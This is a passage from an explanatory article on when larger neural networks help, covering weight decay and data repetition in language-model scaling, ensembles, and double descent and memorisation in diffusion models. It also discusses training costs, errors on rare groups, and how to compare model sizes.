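where N is the number of parameters, R the number of epochs and U the number of distinct tokens. If the model and the dataset both become eight times larger, this formula lowers weight decay by more than 60%, although the ratio has not changed. The two groups used different optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, and this may explain the disagreement.

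Baron and colleagues also reproduced an earlier recipe that kept weight decay and similar settings fixed at every scale. By its fitted formula, the best achievable loss on 100 million tokens was 3.35, and more computation beyond that point raised the loss. Their own recipe, which adjusts the settings and averages several models, brought the loss below 3.20 and kept improving.

### Same ratio, different results

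Whether a larger model is worthwhile can depend on training choices that leave the ratio unchanged, such as the batch size (the number of text sequences the model processes at each step). Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, compared models with 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on one billion tokens, tuning the other main settings each time. The larger model's loss was only 0.012 lower with 512 sequences per batch, but 0.116 lower with 64. Small batches make the gradients noisier, which probably acts as regularisation. Advani and Saxe analyse training that uses all the samples at every step, so their theory does not include this effect.

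A practitioner can also spread parameters over an ensemble by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Yang and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with a single network of twice the width that took the same computation to train. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 lower, so it typically gave the correct token a 17% higher probability. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than their fitted curve predicts for an infinitely large single model.

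Yang and colleagues' theory suggests why. They studied random-feature students with as many trainable weights as samples and no label noise. Late in training, one student's test error grows with the square root of time, as it does for the noisy linear student at α = 1. The growing part of the error comes entirely from differences between students with different random features. Averaging E students divides that part by E, so the ensemble can also train for longer. Averaging cannot remove the errors that all the students share because they trained on the same samples.

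### Diffusion models

The advice to use a large model without early stopping can fail badly for image generators. A diffusion model is trained by a form of regression, in which it receives a noisy image and predicts the noise that was added. To create a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained convolutional networks called U-Nets on small grey photographs of faces, each combined with a fixed number of noise patterns. In one experiment, 2,048 photographs of 1,024 pixels, with eight noise patterns each, gave about 16.8 million numbers to predict. Test error peaked when the network had roughly that many parameters, which supports counting every output when calculating the ratio. Beyond the peak, the error fell again but levelled off above its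 earlier minimum, so the largest fully trained networks were worse than much smaller ones.

Urfin and colleagues explained this with a random-feature model. In their theory, test error starts to rise when the number of trainable weights matches the number of pixels in the clean training images, long before the peak. Past the peak, variance falls as usual, but bias grows. The function that best removes noise from the training images moves any noisy image towards the training images closest to it. A large network can approximate this function closely, so it reproduces individual faces instead of learning what faces have in common. Gradient descent still tends towards small weights, but this leads it towards the memorising function.

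In practice, developers add new noise each time the network sees an image, so the number of noise patterns per image equals the number of epochs, about 2,000 in two standard set-ups. If the same rule held, the peak for those 2,048 small photographs would move to about 4 billion parameters. Practical models would therefore lie on the rising part of the curve before the peak, where enlarging a fully trained model makes it worse.

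Early stopping reversed this result. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each U-Net at its lowest test error, the error fell steadily with size, and large networks did better than any fully trained small one. A separate measure of image quality still showed double descent, though they suspect that choosing the stopping time by that measure would remove it. They used one dataset and networks much smaller than the leading image generators, so the position of the peak in those generators is uncertain.

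### Costs and rare cases

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes, counting repeats. A larger model also needs more compute every time it is used. A developer may therefore prefer a small model even if a larger one would predict better.

Reusing data also makes training slower, because small batches require many sequential steps. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens could need more than 20 years to approach its best stopping point. The compute needed to run the trained models is easier to reduce. Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight such models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

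Average test error can also hide poor predictions for groups or conditions that are rare in the training data. Suppose that one input to the linear model is nonzero only for a group that makes up 1% of the samples. The eigenvalue of its mode is about a hundredth of that for a similar input that varies in every sample, so gradient descent learns it about a hundred times more slowly. At an SNR of 5, optimal weight decay keeps 91% of the weight in a mode with an eigenvalue of 2, but only 9% in one with an eigenvalue of 0.02. The student learns very little about what distinguishes the group, but this barely raises the average error because the input is zero for everyone else.

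Xu and colleagues found that a language model's average loss can change little while its loss on some tokens changes a lot. They hid random tokens in some of the training text, which lowered the average loss of their 1.4-billion-parameter model by 0.03. The loss fell by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens and rose by at least 1 on 5.4%. Many of the largest improvements were in unusual contexts, such as rare names and text in languages other than English. The experiment compared two training methods at one model size, so it does not show whether enlarging a model helps or harms rare cases.

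### What to measure instead

A practitioner can test whether a larger network helps by training several sizes and comparing their errors on held-out data. The sizes should be close together, because the peak in error can be narrow. Weight decay, learning rate and training time need retuning at each size. Otherwise the comparison may only show which size suits the chosen settings.

Kim and colleagues searched for good settings by changing one at a time by a fixed step, such as doubling the weight decay, and keeping any change that lowered the loss. They stopped when no single change helped. This search takes a lot of computation, but small runs can replace part of it. Baron and colleagues fitted their rules to small runs and used those rules to choose nearly optimal settings for a run with 16 times as much computation.

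Comparisons made early in training can mislead. Kim and colleagues saw that with strong weight decay, the loss fell slowly at first and then quickly near the end, dropping below that of a run with weaker decay. Each candidate model should therefore complete its planned training, with validation error recorded throughout to show any overtraining.

When two networks are trained with only the random seed changed, averaging their predictions lowers the squared error, compared with the mean error of the two networks, by exactly a quarter of the average squared difference between their predictions. Measuring that difference requires no labels. If it is large relative to the test error, stronger regularisation or an ensemble is likely to help. If it is small, the networks may still share errors caused by their common training data, and detecting those requires labelled held-out examples. These should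 include enough cases from each important rare group to measure its error separately.
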